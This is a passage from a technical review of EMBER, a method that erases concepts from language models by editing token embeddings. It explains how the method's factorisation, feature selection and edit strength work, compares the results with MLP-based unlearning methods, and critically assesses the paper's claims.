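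They then inspected the clusters by hand and set aside 74 as uninteresting, mostly symbols, word fragments and very small groups. They listed 67 as clear examples of grouping by meaning, including clusters for clothing, body parts, sports teams and family relations. The cluster labelled "Halloween figures" has "vampire", "monsters", "superhero" and "dragons" near its centre. Other clusters reflect spelling or grammar, such as words ending in "-ing". Some labels fit poorly, such as "Many" for a cluster with "both", "between" and "combination" near its centre. But if the embeddings were only placeholders, it's hard to see why sports teams would cluster together.

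Grindrod and Grindrod point out that meaning and fact are hard to separate here. One cluster has Trump, Obama, Putin and Clinton near its centre, but their being politicians is arguably a fact about the world rather than part of what their names mean. It is a very general fact, though. Grouping Putin with politicians doesn't specify which country he leads.

The method also puts each token in exactly one cluster. "Harry" would presumably be grouped with other first names, which would hide anything it shared with "Hogwarts". EMBER allows a token to belong to several groups. It found at least one concept-related direction in the embeddings for each of the 18 concepts in both models, which is further evidence of shared meaning.

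### Rows as addresses

Geva and colleagues also found signs that a row can lead to a fact stored elsewhere. Each attention layer has several heads, each with its own matrices. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last position whose top token was the model's answer. Geva and colleagues then checked whether the link from subject to answer was in the weights of a head. They multiplied the embeddings of the subject's tokens by the head's combined matrix and projected the results onto the vocabulary:

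$$e_t\,W_{VO}\,E^{\top}$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of one of the subject's tokens, and $W_{VO}$ is the matrix that determines what the head passes on from a position. In cases where attention had supplied the answer, it was among the top ten tokens for at least one head 30.2% of the time in GPT-2 and 39.3% of the time in GPT-J. When the answer was in the top ten, the embedding row identifies the subject and the head holds the association. The calculation is approximate because, in a running model, earlier layers have already changed the vectors that the heads receive.

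Sastre and Rosá tested the idea from the other direction, by creating a new embedding row. They added a token to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the larger of the two models in the EMBER experiments, and trained only that token's embedding, using texts about a concept in which the token replaced the concept's name. They did this for the Eiffel Tower, using its Wikipedia article, and for the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo, using a consistent 35-page article written by another language model. They tried ten prompts on each concept, covering facts, summaries, analogies and creative tasks.

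With the Eiffel Tower token, the model answered factual questions correctly and wrote accurate summaries. With the Austral Tower token, its answers were consistent with a large and culturally important tower associated with Montevideo, but it often made up names, dates and heights. When a prompt led up to the tower's location, Montevideo and Buenos Aires were both likely next words.

Both embeddings had the same number of dimensions and were trained in much the same way. The obvious difference is that Llama's frozen weights already contained facts about the Eiffel Tower. Sastre and Rosá conclude that a learned embedding can select and activate a concept already in the model, but does not reliably store new facts.

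The researchers found a similar effect with behaviour. They trained a token's embedding on definitions of recasting, a technique in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence with the mistakes corrected. Given 215 pupils' answers that contained mistakes, the model recast 62.3% of them when told to use the technique named by the new token, compared with 16.7% when the prompt used the word "recasting" and 23.3% when the prompt included no request for corrections. With all the definitions in the prompt, it recast 94.0%. The frozen model could already recast, and the trained embedding triggered this more often than the ordinary word did.

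The tower experiment is small, with one real subject, one invented subject and a qualitative reading of the answers. A different training procedure might have stored more, since earlier work showed that one vector can hold a long text word for word. An embedding added to a finished model may also behave differently from one that was trained alongside the other weights.

Still, the evidence overall favours the view that token embeddings hold general meaning and addresses rather than stored facts. The evidence for meaning is strongest, because meaning appears directly in how the rows are arranged. The evidence for addresses is less direct and comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and one Llama model, with none from Gemma. None of these studies rules out that the row of a common name stores a few specific facts, but the early MLP layers seem to supply far more. If so, an embedding edit mostly blocks a route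 to the facts without deleting them, which would also matter for explaining why they are slow to return after further training.

### Names split into several tokens

Many concepts have no row of their own in the embedding matrix. Geva and colleagues give the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name the tokenizer splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". None of these tokens' rows belongs to him alone, and the model has to combine the tokens before it can retrieve much about him. Averaging their embeddings works badly. Dufter and colleagues found that fastText was less accurate when a subject's name split into several tokens, while the accuracy of BERT, which can combine tokens through attention, stayed about the same.

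Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked at long technical names in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a biomedical model built on Llama 3. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to tell opposing drug groups apart from the model's internal vectors. One pair was adrenergic alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists, and the other was stimulants and depressants of the central nervous system. They wrote 300 prompts for each group. These are the results before the first layer, when the vectors are still plain embeddings:

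| Probe accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One token at a time | Sum of all tokens in the name |
|---|---|---|
| Agonists or antagonists | 52% | 100% |
| Stimulants or depressants | 63% | 100% |

Guessing would score about 50%. Khwaja and colleagues infer that the embeddings already contain the meaning of a drug group, but spread over several tokens.

The probes don't establish this. Before the first layer, the sum for a given name is the same vector in every prompt, so each probe only has to separate two points. A linear classifier can separate any two different points, even if they encode nothing about pharmacology. Shared tokens can explain the low scores for single tokens, since names such as "adrenergic alpha-agonists" and "adrenergic alpha-antagonists" have most of their tokens in common. A better test would train a probe on some drug groups and try it on others.

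Khwaja and colleagues also ran a causal test. They replaced the drug group in a question with another, such as vasoconstrictor agents with bronchoconstrictor agents, so that the other answer became correct. They then copied internal vectors from the model's run on the original question into its run on the changed one to see which restored the original answer. In the early layers, tokens in the middle of the group's name had the largest effect, much larger than its last token. This is better evidence that the model relies on several pieces of a name, but the result partly reflects where the names differ. Both names in this example end in "agents", so that word's embedding doesn't distinguish the two groups.

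A name split into several tokens is harder to erase. Changing the row for "Men" would affect other text that contains the token, but not changing it would leave part of Mennea's name intact. A distinctive fragment such as "demort" is easier to edit because it hardly occurs outside Harry Potter. Embedding edits should therefore suit concepts with their own tokens, which tend to be famous. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may not be an effective target for very narrow or rare concepts. These would often include private individuals and obscure chemicals, which are among the concepts people have most reason to erase.

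## How EMBER finds and subtracts a concept's embedding features

To remove a concept such as Harry Potter from Gemma's embedding table, E, EMBER uses the 300 sentences about the concept and the 300 neutral sentences to determine which of the 256,128 rows to change and what to subtract from each. It follows the framework of PISCES, the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, but applies it to rows of E instead of the values in the MLP layers.

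### Grouping tokens by shared directions

EMBER first lists every distinct token in the 600 sentences. For Harry Potter, this list, $V^*$, contains tokens such as "Hogwarts", words from unrelated articles, and words such as "the" that appear in both sets. EMBER ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which saves computation and focuses the analysis on the concept. The neutral tokens provide contrast. If "Hogwarts" shares a direction with "Dumbledore" but not with words from unrelated articles, that direction probably relates to Harry Potter.

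The expectation that related words share directions goes back to work on much simpler word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. To find the directions, EMBER takes the embeddings of the listed tokens, arranges them as the columns of a matrix and approximates that matrix as a product of two others:

$$E_{V^*}^{\top}\approx ZY$$

Each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is an embedding feature, a direction $z_i$ in embedding space. The coefficient $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the embedding of token $t$. Unlike SNMF, EMBER allows negative coefficients, and it limits how many tokens share a feature rather than how many neurons make up a feature. For each feature, it keeps the 1% of coefficients with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.

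Without that limit, a standard formula would give the best possible factorisation. With it, EMBER has to search, using a procedure called alternating least squares. It fills both matrices with random numbers and then repeats three steps, writing $A$ for the matrix of embeddings:

1. Hold $Y$ fixed and calculate the $Z$ that fits best: $Z\leftarrow AY^{\top}(YY^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}$.
2. Hold $Z$ fixed and calculate the $Y$ that fits best: $Y\leftarrow (Z^{\top}Z+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^{\top}A$.
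3. In each row of $Y$, set all but the largest 1% of coefficients to zero.

The constant $\lambda = 0.0001$ keeps the matrix inverses numerically stable. Between the two updates, EMBER rescales each row of $Y$ to length 1 and adjusts the matching column of $Z$ to keep their product the same. It stops after 500 rounds in a row without real improvement, or after 20,000 rounds in total.

This kind of search can settle on a factorisation that isn't the best one, depending on its random starting values. To test how much this affects the results, Suslik and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times on five concepts, with new starting values and new neutral sentences each time. Concept accuracy after EMBER averaged 52.1% on Gemma and 40.8% on Llama, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 2.6 points. The average outcome is therefore fairly stable, although individual features may differ between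 runs.

They chose 100 features for Gemma after trying 100, 200 and 300 on 11 of the concepts and inspecting the resulting features. They chose 300 sentences per set in the same way. For Llama, whose vectors are about 1.8 times as long, they doubled the number of features to 200. The 11 concepts are also among the 18 in the final evaluation, but the choice was based on how coherent the features looked, not on answers to test questions.

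These settings produce a very coarse description of each embedding. With 100 features, each limited to 1% of the tokens, the average Gemma token has one feature. The average Llama token has two. A Gemma embedding of 2,304 numbers is approximated, on average, by a multiple of a single direction, and some tokens get no feature. The factorisation can find something that a group of tokens has in common, but it probably leaves most of each embedding unexplained.

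### Selecting the concept's features

Most of the 100 or 200 features have nothing to do with the target. EMBER filters them using a label for each token: concept-only, neutral-only or both, depending on which set of sentences contains it. With $T_C$ for the concept-only tokens and $T_N$ for the neutral-only tokens, each feature gets a ratio:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\frac{1}{|T_C|}\sum_{t\in T_C}|Y_{i,t}|}{\frac{1}{|T_N|}\sum_{t\in T_N}|Y_{i,t}|}$$

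As in SNMF, a feature passes if its average strength on concept-only tokens is more than twice its average strength on neutral-only tokens. Suppose, as an invented example, that the sentences contain only seven tokens that are not in both sets, and one feature has these coefficients:

| Token | Label | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | concept-only | 0.9 |
| wand | concept-only | 0.3 |
| homework | concept-only | 0 |
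| bridge | neutral-only | 0 |
| legend | neutral-only | 0.2 |
| tax | neutral-only | 0 |
| castle | neutral-only | 0.2 |

The concept-only average is 0.4 and the neutral-only average is 0.1, so the ratio is 4 and the feature passes. Using averages instead of totals prevents the larger group of tokens from dominating. (The totals here, 1.2 and 0.4, would give a ratio of 3.)

A feature can pass this test without being about the concept. For example, articles about Harry Potter contain many British place names and school subjects, so a feature for either might be much stronger in the concept set. EMBER therefore checks each surviving feature with two separate requests to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the first, the model receives the feature's strongest concept-only tokens, without the concept's name, and describes in one sentence what they share. In the second, it receives the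 name and the description, without the tokens, and decides whether the feature belongs to the concept. EMBER keeps the feature if the model answers yes with a stated confidence of at least 0.85.

The split is meant to avoid confirmation bias. Suslik and colleagues point out that a model given "wizard" and "magic" alongside the name Harry Potter could easily connect them, even if the feature covers fantasy in general. The second request also includes instructions to reject features that are too broad, such as "sport" for basketball, and features where the concept is only one of several themes. However, the model isn't shown the neutral tokens that share a feature, so only the ratio protects against a direction that is also important for unrelated words.

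Very few features survive, with an average of 1.7 per concept for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama according to the paper, though its individual counts for Llama average 2.5. Gemma has a single feature for nine of the 18 concepts, including Heroin, Nazism and World War II. Llama has seven for Gun and five for the culture of Greece. Each model has one feature for Harry Potter, and the one in Gemma groups names such as Hogwarts, Dumbledore, Voldemort and Hermione.

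### Subtracting the concept part

Once EMBER has chosen the set of concept features, $F_C$, the factorisation splits the embedding of each token into three parts:

$$e_t=\sum_{i\in F_C}Y_{i,t}\,z_i+\sum_{i\notin F_C}Y_{i,t}\,z_i+\varepsilon_t$$

They are the contribution of the concept features, the contribution of all other features, and the error $\varepsilon_t$, which is whatever the factorisation failed to describe. EMBER subtracts the concept part, multiplied by the edit strength δ:

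$$e_t\leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F_C}Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

EMBER makes this change only to concept-only tokens with a non-zero coefficient on at least one concept feature. In the invented example, these are "Hogwarts" and "wand". "Homework" is excluded because its coefficient on the feature is zero. "Legend" and "castle" have non-zero coefficients but are excluded because they appeared in the neutral sentences. The rows of all five other tokens in the example, and every row outside the list, stay unchanged.

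In the experiments, EMBER edited between 31 and 86 tokens per concept on Gemma and between 22 and 174 on Llama. Even the largest edit changed less than 0.14% of the vocabulary and fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's parameters. When a concept has only one feature, all the edited rows move along the same line by different amounts, so the edit is a rank-one change, like those of ROME and ROCR.

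EMBER also takes little time and memory. Finding and selecting the features took Suslik and colleagues about 7 seconds per concept on Gemma and 18 on Llama, and the edit itself took about a second. Trying out all the edit strengths took 9 or 10 minutes, nearly all of it spent testing the edited models. Because EMBER doesn't train the model, it needs only about 1 GB of working memory, compared with 26 to 45 GB for RMU.

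### How strong the edit is

Suppose that embeddings had only two dimensions, that the Harry Potter feature pointed in the direction (1, 0), and that "wand" had the embedding (0.3, 0.8). Its coefficient on the feature is 0.3, as in the table above, and the 0.8 represents everything else the model associates with the word. At δ = 1, EMBER removes the Harry Potter part by subtracting 0.3 from the first number and leaves the 0.8 unchanged, so the new embedding is (0, 0.8).

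At δ = 5, EMBER subtracts 1.5, and the row becomes (−1.2, 0.8). The token's Harry Potter component is now four times as large as it was originally and points the other way. A strong edit therefore pushes the token away from the concept instead of just removing the concept from it.

Suslik and colleagues describe the edit as precise, and say that it removes the concept component and leaves the rest of the embedding intact. That description fits δ = 1, but at δ = 50 the edit reverses the concept component and makes it 49 times its original size. They tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 100 and 200, and found that subtracting more than the factorisation had identified often erased more. On Gemma, erasure improved quickly up to about 50 and slowly after that. On Llama, it levelled off somewhere between 50 and 100.

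Side effects also grew as δ rose. On Gemma, the scores for other knowledge and for coherence declined slowly. On Llama, coherence also fell slowly, but other knowledge held steady until δ reached about 50 and then dropped more sharply. Because of this trade-off, Suslik and colleagues choose δ separately for each concept, using the summary score on the validation questions. When they combine EMBER with an MLP method, they first choose δ with EMBER working alone, then search for the other method's settings. The embedding edit is therefore as strong as it would be without the other method, which may be stronger than the combination needs.

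How large such an edit is beside the original embedding depends on how large the concept part was to begin with. The paper defines a relative size for it:

$$\mu_t=\frac{\left\lVert\sum_{i\in F_C}Y_{i,t}\,z_i\right\rVert}{\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

The edit is then δ$\mu_t$ times as long as the original row. For example, the two are equally long when δ = 50 and the concept part was 2% of the row's length, or when δ = 100 and the concept part was 1%.

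A rough calculation suggests that the concept part is usually larger than that. In one comparison, which covered eight concepts and 15 features in total, EMBER edited about 60 Gemma tokens per concept, or around 32 per feature. Each feature may also cover some tokens that EMBER leaves alone, so the calculation assumes 40 tokens per feature, with rows of equal length. The best single direction for any 40 vectors accounts for at least a fortieth of their total squared length, even if the vectors have nothing in common. The typical component along it is therefore at least $1/\sqrt{40}$, or 16%, of a row's length. With a 16% component, the edit at δ = 50 would be about eight times as long as the original row.

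That is only an estimate, because the shares vary from token to token and EMBER, which fits all its features together, may not find the best direction for any one group. Even so, an edit at δ = 50 would be longer than the row it changes unless the typical share were at least eight times smaller than estimated.

The size matters because Gemma and Llama normalise the residual stream to a standard size before passing it to each attention or MLP part, so an embedding's direction matters more than its length. The next table continues the invented example, and its last column shows how much of the unrelated content is left after rescaling the row to length 1.

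| δ | Edited row for "wand" | Length | Unrelated content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 1 | (0, 0.8) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | (−1.2, 0.8) | 1.44 | 0.55 |
| 50 | (−14.7, 0.8) | 14.7 | 0.05 |
| 200 | (−59.7, 0.8) | 59.7 | 0.01 |

EMBER doesn't change the 0.8, but by δ = 50 very little of it reaches the layers. If real embeddings behave like this, a strong edit leaves the rest of the row intact in the table but makes it hard for the model to use. The model would then have trouble using even the parts of the original meaning of "wand" that have nothing to do with Harry Potter.

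Rescaling could also explain why erasure levels off. The row's direction changes a lot between δ = 5 and δ = 50 but hardly changes between 50 and 200, because by then the row already points almost directly away from the concept. Suslik and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the strength at which the direction would nearly stop changing depends on the real values of $\mu_t$.

A strength of 1 isn't enough because EMBER can only subtract what the factorisation found, and the factorisation describes the average Gemma token with one feature. Much of the link between "Hogwarts" and Harry Potter is presumably in the error term, which the edit doesn't change. Raising δ adds a large vector in the opposite direction, which may outweigh this missing content without identifying it.

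EMBER is precise about where it edits, changing a few dozen rows along one or a few directions, but imprecise about how much it removes. Random edits to the same rows, scaled in the same way, erase much less, so EMBER's effect depends on the direction of the edits and not just on damaging the embeddings of well-chosen tokens.

### Why sparse autoencoders did worse

CRISP and PISCES find their features with sparse autoencoders, but Suslik and colleagues argue that autoencoders don't suit an embedding table. Training an autoencoder's encoder takes a great many varied examples. Researchers can normally produce as many as they like by running more text through the model, but an embedding table has only one vector per token. EMBER's factorisation has no encoder to train, because it calculates the coefficients directly for the tokens at hand.

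They tested this on eight concepts: Ancient Rome, Baseball, COVID-19, the culture of Greece, Gambling, Golf, Harry Potter and Heroin. Each autoencoder decomposed the embeddings of the tokens in the 600 sentences. The researchers then selected concept features, projected those directions out of the rows and tuned δ over the same eight values. These are the summary scores, where higher is better:

| Autoencoder | Model | Concepts with usable features | Autoencoder | EMBER, same concepts |
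|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made (Gemma Scope) | Gemma | 4 of 8 | 0.283 | 0.678 |
| Trained on the embedding table | Gemma | 8 of 8 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Trained on the embedding table | Llama | 7 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

Gemma Scope is a public collection of autoencoders trained on the vectors that Gemma 2 models produce as they process text. Suslik and colleagues applied its earliest residual-stream autoencoder to the embeddings. It described them reasonably well, accounting for 74% of their variance with about 100 active features per token, but it had no usable feature for Harry Potter, Greece, Golf or Heroin. The closest features for Harry Potter represented themes such as magic and witchcraft, rather than the proper names that EMBER's feature captured.

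Suslik and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Information about a name is spread over many contexts in running text but concentrated in a few rows of the embedding table, and a dictionary built from running text has no separate direction for those rows. That can't be the whole explanation, because autoencoders they trained on the embedding table itself also did much worse than EMBER.

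A Llama autoencoder four times the size, with 32,768 features, found three to five times as many candidates but scored 0.214, about the same as the smaller one. Editing more tokens didn't help either. On Gemma, the self-trained autoencoder edited 54 tokens, close to EMBER's 60, but erased far less, and the ready-made one edited 223 and erased the least. For Harry Potter and Baseball on Llama, the self-trained autoencoder found three or four features per concept, but no edit strength up to 200 changed concept accuracy. Suslik and colleagues conclude that each autoencoder direction captures only part of what marks a token as belonging to the concept.

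The gap is large enough to justify choosing factorisation, but the comparison changes more than the method. EMBER analyses only the tokens in the 600 sentences, half of which are about the target, so one of its 100 features can easily end up devoted to the concept. The self-trained autoencoders had to spread their features across the whole vocabulary. They also needed a different selection rule, because thousands of features per concept passed the ratio test. Factorising the full table, or training an autoencoder only on the sampled tokens, would show how much of EMBER's advantage comes from the factorisation and how much from the narrow sample.

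### Too many features, or too few

The number of features affects how well EMBER erases a concept. Suslik and colleagues halved and doubled it for the same eight concepts.

| Model | Features | Concept accuracy | Similar-domain accuracy | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 50 | 51.7% | 83.7% | 0.591 |
| Gemma | 100 | 48.7% | 82.0% | 0.623 |
| Gemma | 200 | 53.7% | 85.3% | 0.518 |
| Llama | 100 | 35.3% | 87.7% | 0.816 |
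| Llama | 200 | 28.3% | 83.0% | 0.851 |
| Llama | 400 | 54.3% | 87.7% | 0.567 |

The paper's own settings scored best on both models, but some of the differences don't mean much. EMBER scores 0.623 here with 100 features on Gemma, but 0.72 in the autoencoder comparison, with the same model and the same eight concepts. Gemma's difference between 50 and 100 features is negligible next to that discrepancy. The drop on Llama at 400 features is much too large to dismiss this way.

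The drop probably occurs because a finer factorisation splits the concept. With 400 features, the names of characters, the spells and the school vocabulary might each get its own direction. The filters might then keep only one of these directions, or each direction might carry too little of the concept to matter. Too few features would instead merge the concept with neighbouring subjects.

A poor choice does little harm to the rest of the model. Similar-domain accuracy stayed between 82% and 88% throughout, and MMLU scores barely changed. Suslik and colleagues say that EMBER fails safely in this respect. But for someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge, erasing too little is not a safe failure, and they would need to test the model with a set of questions about the concept to notice it.

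### Tokens with the wrong label

EMBER labels a token concept-only if it appears in the concept sentences but in none of the 300 neutral sentences, which are a very small sample of English. If sentences average 25 tokens, the sample contains 7,500 tokens. A word that makes up one in every 10,000 tokens of ordinary text would then have about a 47% chance of being absent from the sample, so EMBER could label it concept-only even if its meaning is general.

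A mislabeled token is edited only if it also has a share in one of the concept's features. Some general words meet both conditions. On Llama, the edited tokens included "internet" for the COVID-19 pandemic, "prom" for ancient Rome and "muss" for golf. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge this noise. They also found that tokens with a large concept part tend to be distinctive of the concept's Wikipedia page, so the general words should mostly receive smaller edits than the names do. However, a δ of 50 enlarges these smaller edits too.

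The labels can also miss a word that is central to the concept but common elsewhere, because it will probably appear in the neutral sentences. EMBER will then leave it alone. For World War II, this could easily happen to "war", "army" and "German". A larger neutral sample would contain more of the concept's own vocabulary and so make this mistake more frequent, though it would make the opposite mistake rarer. Suslik and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no labels with a score for how much more typical a token is of the concept's page than of other text, which would ease both problems.

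### Why EMBER leaves the output matrix alone

The output matrix U also has a row for "Hogwarts", and EMBER could subtract the concept from it in the same way. Suslik and colleagues suggest that even small changes to U damage the model's writing because U determines the next token directly.

The model uses a row of E only when the text contains that row's token, but it uses every row of U at every position, because it scores the whole vocabulary each time it chooses the next token. Editing 60 rows of E therefore has no effect on a conversation that contains none of those 60 tokens, while the same edit to U changes 60 scores at every step.

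Subtracting more than the factorisation found would be especially harmful here. In the invented two-dimensional model, suppose the text is unrelated to Harry Potter and the final vector is (−1, 0). A token's score is the dot product of this vector and the token's row of U. If the row for "wand" is (0.3, 0.8), its score is −0.3. After an edit at δ = 50, the row is (−14.7, 0.8) and the score is 14.7. The softmax exponentiates scores, so a rise of 15 multiplies the odds of "wand" by more than three million. The model would start writing about wands in unrelated text. No later layer could correct the mistake, whereas an odd vector from E still passes through 26 or 32 layers.

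Gemma's E and U tables start out identical, so leaving U unedited keeps the original rows in the model. Someone who knows this could undo the edit by copying them back into E.

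## What embedding edits achieve and what they damage

Suslik and colleagues erased each of the 18 concepts separately from Gemma and from Llama. They used EMBER alone, each MLP method alone, and EMBER combined with each MLP method, then gave the erased models 50 test questions per concept. An average over all the concepts therefore covers 900 questions per model, with a sampling error of about ±3 points. The main results come from one random seed, but a repeat on five concepts with five seeds gave the same general pattern.

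A separate search tuned each method for every concept and model. Each MLP method had 144 combinations of settings. The search ranked all 144 on erasure and retained knowledge, measured coherence for the best 15, and picked the one with the highest summary score. Adding EMBER meant searching all 144 again, so the MLP method could end up with different settings in the combination than on its own. Any difference between the two results may therefore come partly from the change in settings.

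### Embedding edits alone

EMBER alone reduced multiple-choice concept accuracy from 73.3% to 49.4% on Gemma and from 84.4% to 45.8% on Llama. Guessing gives 25%, so EMBER removed about half of Gemma's accuracy above chance and about two-thirds of Llama's.

RMU, CRISP and SNMF each erased more than that when used alone, leaving concept accuracy between 32.9% and 43.7% on Gemma and between 22.8% and 43.8% on Llama. But they damaged neighbouring subjects much more. Similar-domain accuracy on Gemma was 89.2% before any edit, 86.4% after EMBER, and 70% to 72% after the MLP methods. On Llama it was 92.4% before any edit, 85.4% after EMBER, and 75% to 78% after the MLP methods.

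These scores don't show that EMBER's choice of direction matters. Perhaps any damage to the embeddings of a few dozen distinctive tokens would have the same effect. Suslik and colleagues therefore edited the same rows in two other ways. One control replaced each row with the mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. The other added random noise to each row, scaled to the size of EMBER's edit to that row and multiplied by a strength chosen from the same eight values as δ. These are the concept accuracies:

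| Edit | Gemma, multiple-choice | Gemma, open-ended | Llama, multiple-choice | Llama, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 52.3% | 84.4% | 67.1% |
| EMBER | 49.4% | 25.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Mean embedding | 62.8% | 29.6% | 69.6% | 40.9% |
| Random noise | 62.2% | 30.7% | 76.9% | 47.4% |

On multiple-choice questions, the direction clearly matters. The mean embedding removed 22% of Gemma's accuracy above chance and 25% of Llama's, and noise removed 23% and 13%. EMBER removed 49% and 65%. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different multiple-choice scores for noise, 60.1% and 76.6%, but the conclusion is the same.)

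The direction matters much less on open-ended questions, where replacing the rows with the mean embedding achieved 84% of EMBER's reduction on both models. If the goal were only to stop a model from producing facts about a concept, this replacement would work nearly as well as finding the right direction in the rows.

Suslik and colleagues argue that the gap between EMBER and the controls arises because EMBER removes the concept's component directly, while the controls spread their changes over untargeted directions and leave much of the concept intact. This explanation is reasonable for noise, because a random vector in 2,304 dimensions typically has only about 1/48 of its length along any given direction, so it changes the concept component very little.

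A large part of EMBER's effect probably comes from what the edit adds to the embedding rows, not just from what it removes. Replacing the row for "Hogwarts" with the mean embedding removes everything specific to that token, including its link to Harry Potter. If EMBER worked only by removing information, the mean embedding should erase at least as much, but it erased much less.

The most likely source is overcorrection, because a row that points away from the concept may cause later layers to process the text as if it were about something else. A mean embedding is more like an unreadable word, which the model can often make up for using the surrounding words. For example, if only "Harry" were unreadable in the question about his middle name, "Potter" would still suggest James.

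An edit of the same length towards an unrelated subject would test whether EMBER's particular direction matters. If pushing the Harry Potter tokens towards golf erased as much as EMBER does, any misleading vector would work as well. The closest existing evidence, the comparison with sparse autoencoders, suggests that the direction matters. Their directions were also related to the concept but erased far less, even at the highest strengths.

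EMBER alone had little effect on general ability. MMLU scores fell by 0.5 points on Gemma and 1.4 on Llama. The AlpacaEval average rose from 1.95 to 1.96 on Gemma and fell from 1.96 to 1.91 on Llama. These scores are good evidence that the edit doesn't affect most conversations, but weak evidence about conversations that use the edited tokens, because general instructions probably contain few of them.

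### Combining EMBER with an MLP method

The table compares each MLP method alone with the same method plus EMBER. Concept accuracy should go down and similar-domain accuracy should go up.

| Model and method | Concept, multiple-choice | Similar domain, multiple-choice | Concept, open-ended | Similar domain, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SNMF | 43.7 → 37.7 | 69.9 → 77.8 | 12.9 → 9.7 | 48.2 → 59.6 |
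| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9 → 29.2 | 70.9 → 82.0 | 2.1 → 10.1 | 41.9 → 69.1 |
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4 → 29.9 | 72.4 → 80.8 | 7.3 → 12.0 | 46.0 → 63.8 |
| Llama, SNMF | 43.8 → 29.1 | 75.1 → 76.4 | 10.7 → 6.7 | 53.2 → 56.1 |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9 → 26.9 | 76.6 → 79.2 | 4.8 → 10.8 | 43.4 → 56.0 |
| Llama, RMU | 22.8 → 22.2 | 78.0 → 81.6 | 4.2 → 8.1 | 44.9 → 56.4 |

On multiple-choice questions, every combination did better than the MLP method alone on both measures. Concept accuracy fell by an average of 8.1 points. It barely changed for RMU on Llama, but it was already slightly below chance there, so EMBER had nothing left to remove on this test. The gain for CRISP on Gemma was only 3.7 points, and luck could explain much of it. The gain was larger in the five-seed repeat, where average accuracy fell from 39.4% to 26.9%. Fluency dropped only slightly, with AlpacaEval scores falling by at most 0.05.

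On open-ended tasks, adding EMBER to SNMF lowered concept accuracy, but adding it to CRISP or RMU raised it on both models, from 2.1% to 10.1% for CRISP on Gemma. The abstract's claim that EMBER consistently improves erasure efficacy and specificity across task formats is therefore too strong for efficacy, since four of the six open-ended scores got worse.

A second erasure brings back part of the concept, probably because of the new search for settings. EMBER already removes part of the concept, so the MLP method no longer needs such a strong edit to reach a low multiple-choice score, and milder settings get a better summary score because they spare other knowledge. A milder MLP edit also leaves the model more able to produce facts about the concept.

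The similar-domain scores support this explanation. Combining EMBER with CRISP on Gemma raised open-ended accuracy on similar domains from 41.9% to 69.1%. EMBER only subtracts from a few dozen embeddings, so it could hardly have repaired knowledge that CRISP had damaged. CRISP much more likely did less damage in the first place. In all four cases where open-ended concept accuracy rose, the combination also scored between the MLP method alone and EMBER alone, as expected if the combination applied a weaker version of the MLP method.

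The table therefore compares the best settings found with EMBER to the best found without it. Suslik and colleagues don't report results for adding EMBER while keeping the MLP settings fixed, so the table doesn't isolate what EMBER adds to a given MLP edit. For a developer who can tune both parts, the combined result matters more. On Gemma, CRISP with EMBER keeps 84% of the original open-ended accuracy on similar domains, while CRISP alone keeps 51%. A developer removing dangerous knowledge might still prefer CRISP alone, because its open-ended score of 2% on the erased concept could matter more than the harm to related subjects.

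Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of the main comparison because of its weak multiple-choice results. On a subset of eight concepts, adding EMBER reduced PISCES's multiple-choice concept accuracy from 60.5% to 37.0% on Gemma and from 51.5% to 33.5% on Llama. Open-ended concept accuracy changed slightly, falling from 6.5% to 5.8% on Gemma and rising from 5.3% to 8.5% on Llama. PISCES had the lowest AlpacaEval scores of any method, 1.83 on Gemma and 1.66 on Llama, and these rose to 1.95 and 1.74 with EMBER added. Again, it is not obvious how an embedding edit could make writing more fluent, whereas a milder PISCES edit would.

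When settings were chosen on open-ended questions for the same eight concepts, adding EMBER lowered open-ended concept accuracy for SNMF, CRISP and PISCES on both models. The largest drop was for PISCES on Gemma, from 14.0% to 7.5%. The rise for CRISP under multiple-choice tuning was therefore not an inevitable result of adding an embedding edit.

RMU was the exception. With EMBER, its open-ended accuracy on the concept rose from 5.8% to 11.5% on Gemma and from 3.5% to 15.2% on Llama. On Llama, its multiple-choice accuracy on the concept also rose, from 24.2% to 30.0%, while accuracy on similar domains barely improved, so adding EMBER made the result worse overall. This could happen because the search for RMU's settings keeps EMBER's strength fixed and can't drop the embedding edit when it doesn't help.

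For the other three methods, EMBER made settings chosen on open-ended questions transfer better to multiple choice:

| Multiple-choice concept accuracy, settings chosen on open-ended questions | Gemma, alone | Gemma, with EMBER | Llama, alone | Llama, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNMF | 57.2% | 46.0% | 65.3% | 40.8% |
| CRISP | 58.5% | 24.8% | 61.0% | 38.2% |
| PISCES | 66.8% | 48.0% | 76.0% | 44.0% |

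Some of this improvement comes from EMBER alone. Under the same tuning, EMBER by itself scored 50.5% on Gemma and 48.0% on Llama, so adding PISCES improved the scores by only 2.5 and 4 points. The CRISP result on Gemma is more interesting because EMBER and CRISP together reached chance level, although neither came close on its own.

### Damage to the edited words

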